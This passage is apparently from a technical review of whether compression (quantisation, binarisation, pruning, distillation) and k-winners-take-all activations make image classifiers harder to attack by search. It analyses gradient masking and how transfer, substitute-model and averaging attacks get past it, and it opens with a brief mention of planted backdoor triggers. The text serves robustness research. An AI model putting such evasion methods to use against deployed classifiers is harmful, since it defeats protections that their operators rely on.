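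Hwang and Seok's *What Response Marginals Miss* (October 2026), on a related problem, gives a further reason not to predict query counts from a single number. They studied backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network output a class chosen by whoever planted them. They constructed two families of label-only search problems with the same attack success rates and, for every query, the same distribution of replies. With H possible victims, the best strategy needs a number of queries proportional to log H in one family and to H in the other, because the families differ in which victims each reply rules out. Hwang and Seok then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers that reproduce both kinds of problem and confirmed the predicted query budgets.

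## Does compressing a model make it harder to attack by search?

Engineers compress neural networks to fit them onto phones, cameras and microcontrollers. Two common methods, quantisation and binarisation, round the network's numbers, which can make its scores change in steps instead of smoothly. This often stops attacks that follow changes in the scores, even when misclassified inputs are still nearby. Pruning and distillation shrink a network without rounding its numbers, and neither gave clear protection against a genetic algorithm in the study that tested them.

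### Four ways to compress a network

Quantisation stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. A 32-bit number can take about four billion values, and an 8-bit number only 256. The effect on the scores depends on which numbers the engineer rounds. Rounding only the weights produces a slightly different network whose scores still change continuously with the input. Rounding the activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, makes the scores change in jumps, because an activation stays at one level until its input has moved far enough to reach the next level.

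Binarisation is the extreme case, in which every weight and activation is +1 or −1. Each activation then depends only on the sign of its input, so a change that doesn't flip that sign has no effect on it. But many binary networks have shortcut connections that carry unrounded values around the binary units, so their scores can change gradually even when no signs flip.

Pruning deletes weights that contribute little. A pruned ReLU network is still made of linear pieces that meet at kinks, so there is no reason to expect pruning to create new plateaus.

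Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher network. During training, the program divides the logits by a number called the temperature, which makes the teacher's small probabilities count for more. Setting the temperature back to 1 after training can leave the student with very large logits. Its probabilities are then nearly constant away from the decision boundary, as in the tanh(1000F) example. Defensive distillation uses this effect deliberately.

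### How rounding hides a slope

Suppose a classifier reports its scores in steps of 1/256, or about 0.0039. The attacker alters the image slightly, and the true score falls by 0.001. The attacker sees a difference only if the true score crosses a rounding threshold, which happens about 26% of the time. A change ten times as large lowers the true score by 0.01 if the slope stays the same, and that always crosses two or three thresholds.

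| Probe length (true slope 1) | True change | Reported change | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 (74%) or 0.0039 (26%) | 0 or 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0078 (44%) or 0.0117 (56%) | 0.78 or 1.17 |

The short probe's estimates are correct when averaged over many starting points, because 26% of 3.9 is about 1. NES can therefore average out the steps if the scores of its query points vary by about one step or more.

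Curvature causes larger errors in longer probes. With rounding this coarse, the margin function F can be wrong by up to 0.0039. Even if the gradient-Lipschitz constant L is only 1, the best probe radius is 0.125 and the estimated slope can be wrong by up to 0.125, so no probe radius guarantees the right sign for a slope of 0.1. With scores rounded to four decimal places, the largest error was 0.02.

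TensorFlow Lite, which runs networks on small devices, outputs 8-bit probabilities in exactly these steps, up to a maximum of 255/256. It therefore outputs 255/256 for every true probability above about 0.994. A two-class network reaches 0.994 when the gap between its logits is about 5.1. If an attack starts from an image that the network classifies more confidently than this, every comparison is a tie until a single change lowers the probability below about 0.994.

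### Transferred attacks expose the masking

A transferred attack can show whether a quantised network is hard to fool or only hard to search. The attacker creates adversarial examples on the full-precision version, whose scores have no coarse steps, and tests them on the quantised version. If these examples fool the quantised network more often than a direct attack does, the direct search missed nearby inputs that the network misclassifies.

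Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, ran this comparison on three small networks for microcontrollers. One classified CIFAR-10 photographs, one detected whether a picture contained a person, and one identified diseases of coffee plants. They converted each trained network to 16-bit and 8-bit versions, which barely changed its accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 88.3% at full precision, 88.2% with 16 bits and 87.5% with 8 bits. They chose attack settings that worked on the full-precision networks and reused them on the 16-bit and 8-bit versions.

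The table gives the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack:

| Attack | Full precision | 16-bit, direct | 16-bit, transferred | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 72.0% | 31.3% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack, L2 | 47.3% | 46.6% | 51.5% | 67.8% | 56.3% |
| Square Attack, L-infinity | 6.1% | 16.4% | 37.4% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
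| Boundary Attack | 7.7% | 8.0% | 63.1% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 22.0% | 66.3% | 13.0% | 66.2% |

The L-infinity version of Square Attack gives the clearest evidence of gradient masking. With a limit of 0.015 and 1,000 steps, the direct attack left the 8-bit network 82.3% accurate, but the transferred examples left it only 29.9% accurate. At least 52% of the test images therefore had a misclassified version that the direct search didn't find. On the other two tasks as well, all three score-based attacks lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy more when transferred.

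The size of the probes explains much of the pattern. ZOO's probes of 0.0001 are less than a thirtieth of an 8-bit step, and the attack found no adversarial examples for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network. A 16-bit number has 256 times as many levels as an 8-bit one, but was still too coarse for ZOO on two of the three tasks. Square Attack makes much larger changes, and it always did better attacking the 16-bit networks directly than by transfer.

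Costa and Pinto also estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 from small differences in the output and counted how many entries were zero. The share was 70.2% at full precision, 72.7% with 16 bits and 88.2% with 8 bits. This is the only study discussed here that measured how flat compression had made a trained network's scores. Because the share was already high at full precision, something other than quantisation must have caused many of the zeros. Some probabilities may have been too close to 1 to change in 32-bit arithmetic. Even so, the share of nonzero entries fell by 60% between full precision and 8 bits.

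They note that Bernhard and colleagues had earlier found vanishing and exploding gradients when they quantised activations, but not when they quantised only the weights. This fits the idea that the steps come from rounding the activations.

### Did quantisation also move the boundary?

Label-only attacks found adversarial examples for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network as often as for the original, but with larger perturbations. The average L2 length of the Boundary Attack's perturbations rose from 0.19 to 1.38 on CIFAR-10 and from 7.15 to 25.56 on the coffee images. Costa and Pinto conclude that the decision boundary moves farther from the inputs as precision falls.

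Their own transfer results, however, suggest that the Boundary Attack's average distance of 1.38 mostly reflects an unfinished search. They used AutoAttack on the full-precision CIFAR-10 network to create examples that changed no pixel value by more than 0.004, about one 8-bit step. These examples cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 9.8%. Such a perturbation has an L2 length of at most 0.22, so nearly nine in ten of the images that the 8-bit network classified correctly were within 0.22 of the boundary.

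Rounding the image can stop that search early. A step of L2 length 0.1, spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers of an 8-bit image, changes each number by about 0.0018. That is less than half of an 8-bit step, so rounding removes the change. A label-only attack needs steps of roughly this size or smaller in its final stage.

Costa and Pinto also use results from the white-box attack DeepFool to argue that the boundary is more distant, but those results may have other explanations. On CIFAR-10, the full-precision network classified 6.6% of DeepFool's examples correctly, the 16-bit version 46.1% and the 8-bit version 78.4%. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so a tiny random shift in the boundary would put about half of its examples back on the correct side, which would explain the 16-bit result. DeepFool's average change to each input value was also only 0.001, so rounding to 8 bits would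 erase most of it.

Adversarial training did move the boundary. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, it increased the average length of DeepFool's perturbations from 0.08 to 0.42 and accuracy under the L-infinity Square Attack from 6.1% to 66.0%. Converting that network to 8 bits raised its accuracy under the attack to 79.0%, less than 3 points below its accuracy on unaltered images. The first gain in accuracy reflects a more distant boundary, but the second probably comes from masking, as in the network without adversarial training.

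They also converted the quantised networks back to full precision and compared their gradients with the original's. On CIFAR-10 and the person-detection task, they reported a cosine of 0.00, meaning the gradients were perpendicular. This result is doubtful, because AutoAttack's examples could hardly have transferred so well if it were true. *AERIAL* (2026), a study of networks that classify electrical recordings of the brain, found a cosine of 0.998 between a full-precision network and an 8-bit one trained with simulated rounding. Its 8-bit networks were also almost equally accurate under direct white-box attacks (about 22.5%) and transferred ones (about 22.8%). Quantisation had barely changed what those networks computed, so an attacker who could get around the rounding gained nothing from using the full-precision network instead.

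### A surrogate attack and a two-class failure

An attacker usually doesn't have the full-precision original, but can train a substitute. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking TinyML*, sent 50,000 training images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 network and recorded only the labels. They trained larger networks on these labels, and these substitutes gave the same label as the target on about 83% of images. They used PGD, a white-box attack that takes many small gradient steps, to craft adversarial examples on the substitutes with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. These examples reduced the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. The 50,000 queries average 50 for each of the 1,000 images attacked, and attacking more images would need no further queries.

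Huckelberry and colleagues describe the attack as specific to quantised networks, but it worked almost as well at full precision, where it cut accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%. Quantisation did weaken the competing attacks. The team copied the results for those attacks from Costa and Pinto, who had given the L-infinity Square Attack a limit about half as large, so the comparison also favours the substitute method. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) says that transferred attacks are often more successful against quantised networks than against full-precision ones. In Huckelberry and colleagues' experiment, the difference was less than 3 percentage points.

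In the copied results, neither the Boundary Attack nor GeoDA reduced the 8-bit network's accuracy at all on the person-detection task, which has only two classes. Huckelberry and colleagues argue that these attacks fail because the boundary between two classes is simple. Both attacks also failed completely on the full-precision network, so quantisation can't be the cause. The boundary wasn't far from the inputs either, since transferred AutoAttack examples with a perturbation limit of 0.004 cut the 8-bit network's accuracy to 2.2%.

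A fault in the attacks' set-up seems more likely. The Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the network assigns to the wrong class. If the network labels all noise "no person", the attack can't start for pictures without a person, but it should start for every picture with one. Having only two classes could therefore explain failure on about half the images, but not on all of them.

### Do discrete weights make the boundary rough?

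Before these experiments, Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019) argued in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* that restricting a network's parameters introduces "discontinuities and non-smoothness in its decision boundary". Attackers use gradients to create adversarial examples, and gradients of a non-smooth function are hard to compute, so binary networks, whose parameters are restricted to two values, should be harder to attack.

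This argument concerns how easily an attacker finds a misclassified input, not how far that input is from the original. It also combines the effects of binary weights and binary activations. A network with weights of +1 and −1 is still smooth if its activation functions are smooth. The jumps come from the binary activations, which Panda and colleagues count among the parameters.

They didn't measure smoothness, and their only attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a white-box attack that takes one gradient step of the full allowed size. On CIFAR-10, the binary network held up better than its full-precision counterpart for changes of up to 2/255. The order reversed for larger changes:

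| Largest change per pixel value | Binary: accuracy | Binary: share retained | Full precision: accuracy | Full precision: share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.5% | – | 86.5% | – |
| 8/255 | 55.1% | 68% | 61.1% | 71% |
| 16/255 | 45.9% | 56% | 55.2% | 64% |
| 32/255 | 38.6% | 47% | 47.1% | 54% |

Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their intuition. On MNIST, a binary network with 600 neurons per layer also did worse than the full-precision one at larger changes, but a binary network with 6,144 did better. Since both binary networks had binary activations, discontinuity alone can't explain the results.

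Rounding the input had a much larger effect. A full-precision network trained on images with four intensity levels instead of 256 was 82% accurate on unaltered images, about 79% under changes of 8/255 or 16/255, and 39.6% under changes of 32/255. The four levels are 64 apart, and the rounding formula places every value in the middle of its level, 32 from the edge. We would expect these results if rounding completely removed the two smaller changes.

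An attacker who alters the original photograph before it is rounded has more options. If pixel values are spread evenly within each level, about one in eight is within 8 steps of the edge the attacker wants to cross. Moving one of these pixels across the edge changes its rounded value by a full level of 64. Most small changes don't affect the network's output, but those that push the right pixels across an edge have a large effect.

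### BreakingBED: a genetic algorithm against compressed networks

In *BreakingBED*, Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues (2021) attacked uncompressed, pruned, distilled and binary networks, using methods that included the genetic algorithm GenAttack. The pruned networks had lost half of the chosen units or weights. The distilled networks were the same size as the uncompressed ones but had learned from a teacher network at a temperature of 30. The binary networks used either XNOR-Net, which multiplies its binary results by scaling factors, or ABC-Net, which approximates each layer with one or more sets of binary numbers.

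Vemparala and colleagues ran GenAttack on CIFAR-10 for up to 200 generations, with a population of 16 and a limit of 8 intensity steps (about 0.031). They show the results only as graphs, and describe the binary networks as "strong" against the attack and all the other networks, including the pruned and distilled ones, as "brittle". A second query attack, LocalSearch, also did less damage to the binary networks than to the full-precision ones.

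The ImageNet results are more informative. The population was six, so 200 generations took about 1,200 queries. The table shows accuracy at a limit of 8 intensity steps and the share of images that GenAttack moved into its target class. The last column gives accuracy after one white-box FGSM step with the same limit.

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GenAttack | Share of accuracy retained | Target class reached | Accuracy after FGSM |
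|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 21.3% | 28% | 12.8% | about 12% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.0% | 16.4% | 24% | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| ResNet-18, pruned | 67.6% | 12.3% | 18% | 12.8% | 4.0% |
| ResNet-18, XNOR-Net | 49.1% | 13.1% | 27% | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| ResNet-18, ABC-Net with one set | 51.1% | 17.6% | 34% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

The binary XNOR network was hardly more robust than the ordinary ResNet-18 when measured by the share of accuracy each retained. GenAttack pushed many images out of their correct class on both networks, but it reached its target class on 14.5% of images for the ResNet-18 and only 0.6% for the XNOR network.

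This looks more like a stalled search than a distant boundary. Raising the limit from 8 to 12 intensity steps increased the target rate from 14.5% to 22.4% on the ordinary network, but only from 0.64% to 0.78% on the XNOR network. Doubling the number of generations on the ABC network increased the target rate from 1.48% to 1.62%, and the network's accuracy didn't fall. Random noise in the starting population may have caused much of the initial loss of accuracy, with the search making little progress afterwards. GenAttack's shrinking mutations may also have kept the search on a plateau.

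The FGSM results support this interpretation. One white-box step reduced the XNOR network's accuracy to 2.2%, while GenAttack's 1,200 queries reduced it only to 13.1%, so GenAttack failed to find some misclassified inputs within the same limit. The two binary networks retained about 4.5% of their accuracy under FGSM, less than the ordinary ResNet-18's 7.5%. However, any wrong class counts as a success for FGSM, so these results don't show whether the target classes could be reached within that limit. A targeted white-box attack on the binary networks would have tested that directly.

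The white-box results on CIFAR-10 also suggest a slower search. Vemparala and colleagues counted a network as broken once its accuracy fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. PGD broke the ordinary and pruned ResNet-20 networks within 5 steps, the distilled one after 15, and the binary ones after 20 to about 60. PGD eventually broke all of these networks under the same perturbation limit, so each had misclassified inputs within that limit. Only the XNOR version of the deeper ResNet-56 never broke.

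The pruned networks are a useful comparison because pruning removes capacity without adding steps. They were at least as easy to attack as the originals, so a smaller network isn't necessarily harder to search. Distillation slowed FGSM and PGD, which Vemparala and colleagues attribute to gradients that were too small, but it didn't stop a stronger white-box attack that works on the logits. Distillation may have given little protection against GenAttack because GenAttack's fitness function uses the logarithm of the odds, which undoes much of the flattening.

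Vemparala and colleagues offer two explanations for the binary networks' resistance. The first is the rounding of weights and activations, though they didn't measure how it affects the scores. The second is based on heat maps of the image regions that influence a prediction. On a photograph of a car, the binary network relied on a smaller region, which they suggest makes the critical pixels harder to find.

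The second explanation doesn't fit GenAttack well. If an attack changes every pixel independently and at random, by the same typical amount, the typical component of the change along the gradient is the same whether the gradient is spread over the whole image or concentrated in a small part of it. A small critical region should matter more to attacks that alter a few pixels at a time, such as LocalSearch.

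### ARBiBench: the result depends on the attack and the dataset

*ARBiBench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a full-precision ResNet-18 with seven binary versions. The figures below are accuracy under attack divided by accuracy on unaltered images, with changes to each image limited to an L-infinity norm of 0.03. Square Attack had 5,000 queries per image and the other attacks had 10,000. SPSA is a score-based attack that estimates gradients from random perturbations. Evolutionary is a label-only attack based on an evolution strategy.

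| Attack | CIFAR-10: full precision | CIFAR-10: binary | ImageNet: full precision | ImageNet: binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 58.5% | 51.5–57.6% | 32.2% | 48.1–58.5% |
| NATTACK | 7.1% | 1.3–15.9% | 0.3% | 1.5–5.4% |
| Square Attack | 18.2% | 17.5–28.4% | 0.1% | 1.5–10.4% |
| Boundary Attack | 63.7% | 68.1–74.8% | 79.3% | 66.6–71.9% |
| Evolutionary | 37.8% | 78.5–81.7% | 49.5% | 79.1–84.0% |

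Zhao and colleagues' table doesn't support their conclusion that binary networks are consistently more robust to black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, five of the seven binary networks did worse than full precision against NATTACK, and all seven did worse against SPSA. All seven did better than full precision against the Boundary Attack on CIFAR-10, but worse against it on ImageNet.

NATTACK's success on CIFAR-10 is plausible even if the scores have many small jumps, because the attack learns a normal distribution of inputs around the image and so averages over many nearby points, as NES does.

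The Evolutionary attack is the clearest case of a search failing to find misclassified images that exist. On CIFAR-10, white-box PGD with the same limit left the full-precision network with 7.9% of its accuracy and the binary networks with at most 4.6%. Nearly all of the images therefore had a misclassified version within that limit. The Evolutionary attack found one for about 68% of those images on the full-precision network, but for only 19% to 22% on the binary ones. The gap was smaller for the Boundary Attack, which found one for 39% on the full-precision network and 25% to 33% on the binary ones.

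Roughness could explain these gaps, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure it. Instead, they repeat the argument that binary networks rely on smaller image regions. Neither explanation accounts for the Boundary Attack's opposite result on ImageNet.

Boundary distance also varies with the training data. PGD did more damage to binary networks than to full-precision ones on CIFAR-10, but less on ImageNet. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues trained both kinds of network on ten ImageNet classes. The full-precision network was more robust to PGD when trained on 6,000 images per class, but the binary network was more robust when trained on 1,200. Researchers who compare the two on a single dataset could therefore mistake an effect of the amount of training data for an effect of binarisation.

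Transferred attacks, which exposed masking in the 8-bit networks, are less useful against binary networks, because a binary network learns its own weights from the start, whereas an 8-bit network is a rounded copy of its original. Adversarial examples from the full-precision network did little damage to the binary networks, but examples from one binary network often fooled the others. An attacker targeting a binary network would therefore do better to train a binary substitute.

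### Low-bit networks in 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent low-bit studies discussed here use white-box or transferred attacks, so they show how rounding affects small and large changes but not how many queries a search needs. *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025) tested ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet at several levels of precision. The low-bit versions resisted small pixel changes better, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the changes grew. Adversarial patches, which heavily alter one area of an image, still worked on 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit networks when created on a 32-bit one. Both results fit the idea that rounding makes a network respond in steps, which hide small changes but not large ones.

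Plateaus can even help someone who knows the weights. Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, studied images partly covered by a block of a single colour. As the colour changes, a binary network's output stays constant over whole ranges of colours and then jumps. A checker can work out where the jumps are and test one colour from each range, so it can check every colour in polynomial time, meaning the work grows only moderately with the size of the problem. A black-box attacker who tries slightly different colours would see no change most of the time.

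*Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (November 2026) provides the most direct test of plateau width, though in a different type of model. It examines networks that look up patterns of bits in memory tables instead of multiplying by weights. Before the lookup, a "thermometer" converts each input number into bits by comparing it with a series of thresholds. A change that crosses no threshold leaves every bit, and therefore the model's output, the same. Using more thresholds narrows the plateaus, and in tests on network-intrusion data this could substantially raise the attack success rate even when accuracy on unaltered inputs barely changed.

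This comparison is closer to a controlled experiment than the others because it varies the width of the plateaus within one type of model. But adding thresholds also reduces the smallest input change that can have any effect. With thresholds at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, an input of 0.6 must move by 0.1 before any bit changes. With thresholds every 0.05, starting at 0.025, it must move by only 0.025. The decision boundary may therefore have become both closer to the inputs and easier to find.

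## Can a network be protected by making its function discontinuous?

In binary networks, jumps in the scores are a side effect of compression. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, proposed adding jumps on purpose. Their defence replaces a network's ReLU units with k-winners-take-all (k-WTA), an activation function that keeps only the largest values in each layer. They hoped to make adversarial examples hard to find, not to remove them, so the decision boundary may stay close to the inputs.

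### How k-winners-take-all creates jumps

For a layer with N outputs y, the function is

φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is one of the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

The designer chooses a sparsity ratio γ, and k is γN rounded down. In an image network, the function ranks a layer's values together across all channels and positions.

Take a layer of five numbers with γ = 0.4, so that k = 2. Suppose a tiny change to the image lowers the third number from 2.001 to 1.999:

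| Unit | Value before | k-WTA before | Value after | k-WTA after | Weight in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.200 | 0 | 1.200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.001 | 2.001 | 1.999 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.000 | 0 | 2.000 | 2.000 | −1 |

The third unit drops out and the fifth takes its place, so the weighted sum reaching the next layer falls from 7.002 to 1.000. With ReLU units, all five values would pass through, and the sum would fall only from 5.852 to 5.848.

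When two units swap places, their values are almost equal, so the jump is that shared value times the difference between their weights, here 2 × 3 = 6. A smaller γ raises the cut-off a unit must reach to win, which makes the jumps larger. If a layer's values follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations when γ is 0.2 and 1.28 when γ is 0.1. When γ is 0.5, the cut-off is zero and the jumps almost disappear.

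Xiao and colleagues also argue that the jumps are dense. They prove that in a wide enough layer with random weights, any input that differs enough from the original has a different set of winners. The required width is at least proportional to A log A, where A = m/(γβ), m is the number of inputs and β is the square of the ratio between the perturbation's length and the image's. For a small colour image with a Euclidean length of 28, a perturbation of length 1.7 and γ = 0.1, A is about 8 million. If the theorem's unstated constant is 1, the layer needs about 130 million units, far more than any layer of the ResNet-18 they tested.

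The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee dense jumps in a real network, but measurements show them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, plotted the margin function of a k-WTA network along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. Even over this short distance, the margin jumped from one roughly constant level to another.

### Why the jumps don't prevent training

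Training follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and a small change in the weights can also swap winners. Xiao and colleagues still trained their networks without difficulty. They offer a second theorem as an explanation. If a layer is wide enough, different training images activate sets of winners that don't overlap, so training can adjust the weights for one image with almost no effect on the others.

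This can't be literally true at the settings Xiao and colleagues used. With γ = 0.1, each image activates a tenth of the layer's neurons, so at most ten images can have sets of winners that don't overlap, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the sets overlap somewhat in practice.

Their other argument is more convincing. The training loss adds up the losses on many images, and a small adjustment to the weights changes the winners for only a few of them, so the total barely jumps. When Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss during training, it changed mostly smoothly with the weights. An attacker works on one image, so the jumps aren't averaged out.

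Small values of γ slowed training. For values below 0.2, training started with a larger γ, which was lowered in small steps, with two more passes through the data after each step. When γ was below about 0.1, accuracy fell sharply both with and without an attack.

### The claimed robustness and two replies

Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 0.031. They ran PGD and other white-box attacks for 20 to 40 steps. Their only black-box tests used transferred examples, made on a VGG19 network in the tests below. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the released k-WTA networks with a method that averages over nearby points. The table shows accuracy, with γ = 0.1 for the k-WTA networks:

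| Training | Activation | Unaltered images | PGD | Transferred examples | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 18.9% | – |
| Ordinary | k-WTA | 89.3% | 13.3% | 62.6% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 71.0% | – |
| Adversarial | k-WTA | 78.9% | 51.4% | 73.4% | 0.16% |

Xiao and colleagues took the transfer results as evidence against gradient masking, because the white-box attacks were more effective than the black-box ones. But a transferred example can fail because the two networks differ. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't disprove a claim of 13% or even 50% accuracy under attack.

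Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated instead of rising steadily, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then estimated an average slope at each step from 20,000 random points around the image, drawn with a standard deviation of 8/255 for each pixel value. After 100 steps, or 2 million evaluations per image, the network misclassified almost every image.

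The last row of the table is the strongest evidence against k-WTA. The adversarially trained ReLU network kept 43.6% accuracy under the strongest attack that Xiao and colleagues tried, while the adversarially trained k-WTA network kept only 0.16% under the averaging attack. The jumps in the k-WTA network's function probably also weakened the attack used during training, so the network never learned to resist stronger ones.

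Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, tested k-WTA against attackers who hold some of the training images and can query the network for labels. The attacker trains a small substitute on those labels, uses it to create more images, queries their labels and trains again. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this takes about 400,000 queries, but the attacker can reuse the substitute for every later attack. The attacker then runs MIM, a white-box method that adds momentum to its gradient steps, on the substitute and transfers the results:

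| Share of training images the attacker has | Undefended network: accuracy | k-WTA network: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25% | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75% | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100% | 25.9% | 13.5% |

The k-WTA network did worse at every level. Mahmood and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy on unaltered images, which they trace to a difference in software. But its accuracy on those images was only about 5 percentage points lower, which can't account for gaps of 24 to 26 points. When the attacker trained the substitute on the original labels and sent no queries, the two networks were equally accurate, at about 38%.

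An attack that uses a substitute model may work despite the jumps because the substitute can't reproduce them. The substitute learns the broad pattern of the labels from many separate points, and its ReLU units make it a continuous function that the attacker can follow. Mahmood and colleagues didn't test attacks that rely on queries alone, arguing that even slight randomness makes such attacks fail. That argument doesn't apply to k-WTA, which always produces the same output for the same image.

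### Why averaging recovers a slope

The mean of the margin function F over a small ball around the input changes only slightly when the attacker moves the ball a tiny distance, even if F jumps at thousands of places in the ball. This is because almost all the points inside the ball stay the same.

With a Gaussian cloud of points instead of a ball, the slope of the mean has a simple formula. Let p be the density of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in every direction. The blurred function is

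F_σ(x) = ∫ F(z) p(z − x) dz

Here x appears only in p, so we can differentiate p and leave F alone. Since p(v) is proportional to exp(−‖v‖²/2σ²), the gradient of p(z − x) with respect to x is p(z − x)(z − x)/σ². Writing z = x + σδ, where δ is a vector of standard normal random numbers, gives

∇F_σ(x) = (1/σ) E[F(x + σδ) δ]

where E stands for the average over δ. Because δ and −δ are equally likely, this also equals

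(1/2σ) E[(F(x + σδ) − F(x − σδ)) δ]

which is the quantity that NES estimates from queries. The derivation never uses a derivative of F, so it holds for functions with jumps. If F always lies between −1 and 1, the slope of F_σ is at most about 0.8/σ and its gradient-Lipschitz constant L is at most about 1/σ².

The staircase from the first section, a straight line of slope 1 rounded to steps of 0.01, shows how wide the cloud has to be:

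| σ | Smallest slope of the blurred staircase | Largest slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 4.0 |
| 0.003 | 0.66 | 1.34 |
| 0.005 | 0.99 | 1.01 |

A cloud with a standard deviation of half a step recovers the original slope almost exactly.

On the staircase, averaging the gradients of F at the same points instead gives zero, however many points the attacker uses, because each gradient is zero. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average when F is continuous and piecewise smooth, as in a ReLU network, but it omits the contribution of any jumps in F. Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as a black-box attack that uses finite differences, which would include the jumps, but their printed formula averages gradients.

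### The 2022 smoothing attack

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, turned averaging into an add-on for existing attacks. They call it WT, after the Weierstrass transform, a mathematical name for Gaussian blurring. WT-PGD averages the gradients at 16 points around the current image before each step. WT-ZOO does the same with the pixel updates that ZOO estimates from scores. The table shows the accuracy of k-WTA networks, again ResNet-18s:

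| Attack | Gradients per image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 10 | 58.0% | 44.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 100 | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| WT-PGD, 10 steps | 160 | 33.1% | 24.1% |
| WT-PGD, 100 steps | 1,600 | 30.7% | 15.3% |
| ZOO | none | 70.2% | 55.2% |
| WT-ZOO | none | 64.5% | 43.2% |

WT-PGD with 10 steps uses only 60% more gradients than PGD with 100 steps, but it lowered accuracy by a further 15 points on CIFAR-10. Averaging was therefore a better use of computation than taking more steps. The gain for ZOO was smaller on CIFAR-10, and WT-ZOO needs about 16 times as many queries as ZOO for the same number of steps. If WT-ZOO keeps ZOO's usual probe radius of 0.0001, most of its probes miss the jumps and a few give enormous slopes, so an average of 16 is still unreliable.

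Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that their estimate of the blurred loss becomes more accurate as the number of points grows. Their proof assumes a Lipschitz continuous network, so it doesn't cover k-WTA. Averaging gradients instead of scores may also explain part of the gap between their 30.7% and the near-zero accuracy that Tramèr and colleagues reached. The two teams' networks also differed, since plain PGD reduced accuracy much less here than in the original tests of the ordinarily trained k-WTA network.

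They also attacked networks that add random noise to their calculations. Against one of these, PNI, accuracy was 50.6% under plain PGD, 49.1% when the attack averaged 16 repeats at the same point, 48.7% when it averaged 16 nearby points, and 34.8% when it did both. This fits the idea that averaging repeats removes random noise and averaging nearby points removes fixed roughness. But the combined attack used 256 gradients per step instead of 16, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

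### When averaging fails

As with NES, averaging removes only roughness that is narrow compared with the cloud. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that a σ of about 0.05 worked best in their tests, which used images with normalised pixel values. A smaller σ left the roughness in place, and a larger one produced samples too different from the original image to give useful directions.

If the roughness is as wide as the perturbation limit, no σ works well. Suppose the attacker may move up to 0.5 either way along a line, and F has two dips. The one 0.2 to the left falls to 0.05, and the one 0.4 to the right falls to −0.05, which is a misclassification. An attacker with a short probe may descend into the left dip and stop there. A cloud wide enough to blur the dips together also covers many points beyond the limit, so its slope partly reflects inputs that the attacker can't use. Restarting the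 search from several places works better in this case.

Averaging can also cost more queries than the attacker has. If roughness causes a share s of the variance in the score differences, the attacker needs 1/(1 − s) times as many queries for an equally accurate gradient. That is 10 times as many at 90% and 100 times at 99%. The table shows the typical cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one for an image with 3,072 input numbers, assuming that the attack uses scores:

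| Points per step | Smooth function | 99% of the variance is roughness |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 20,000 | 0.87 | 0.18 |

An attacker limited to 10,000 queries couldn't complete even one step that uses 20,000 points. Tramèr and colleagues wanted to show that adversarial examples existed, not to save queries, so their 2 million evaluations aren't the minimum an attack needs. Their result shows that k-WTA leaves misclassified inputs nearby, but not how much the jumps slow down an attacker with a small query budget.

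### How to test for gradient masking

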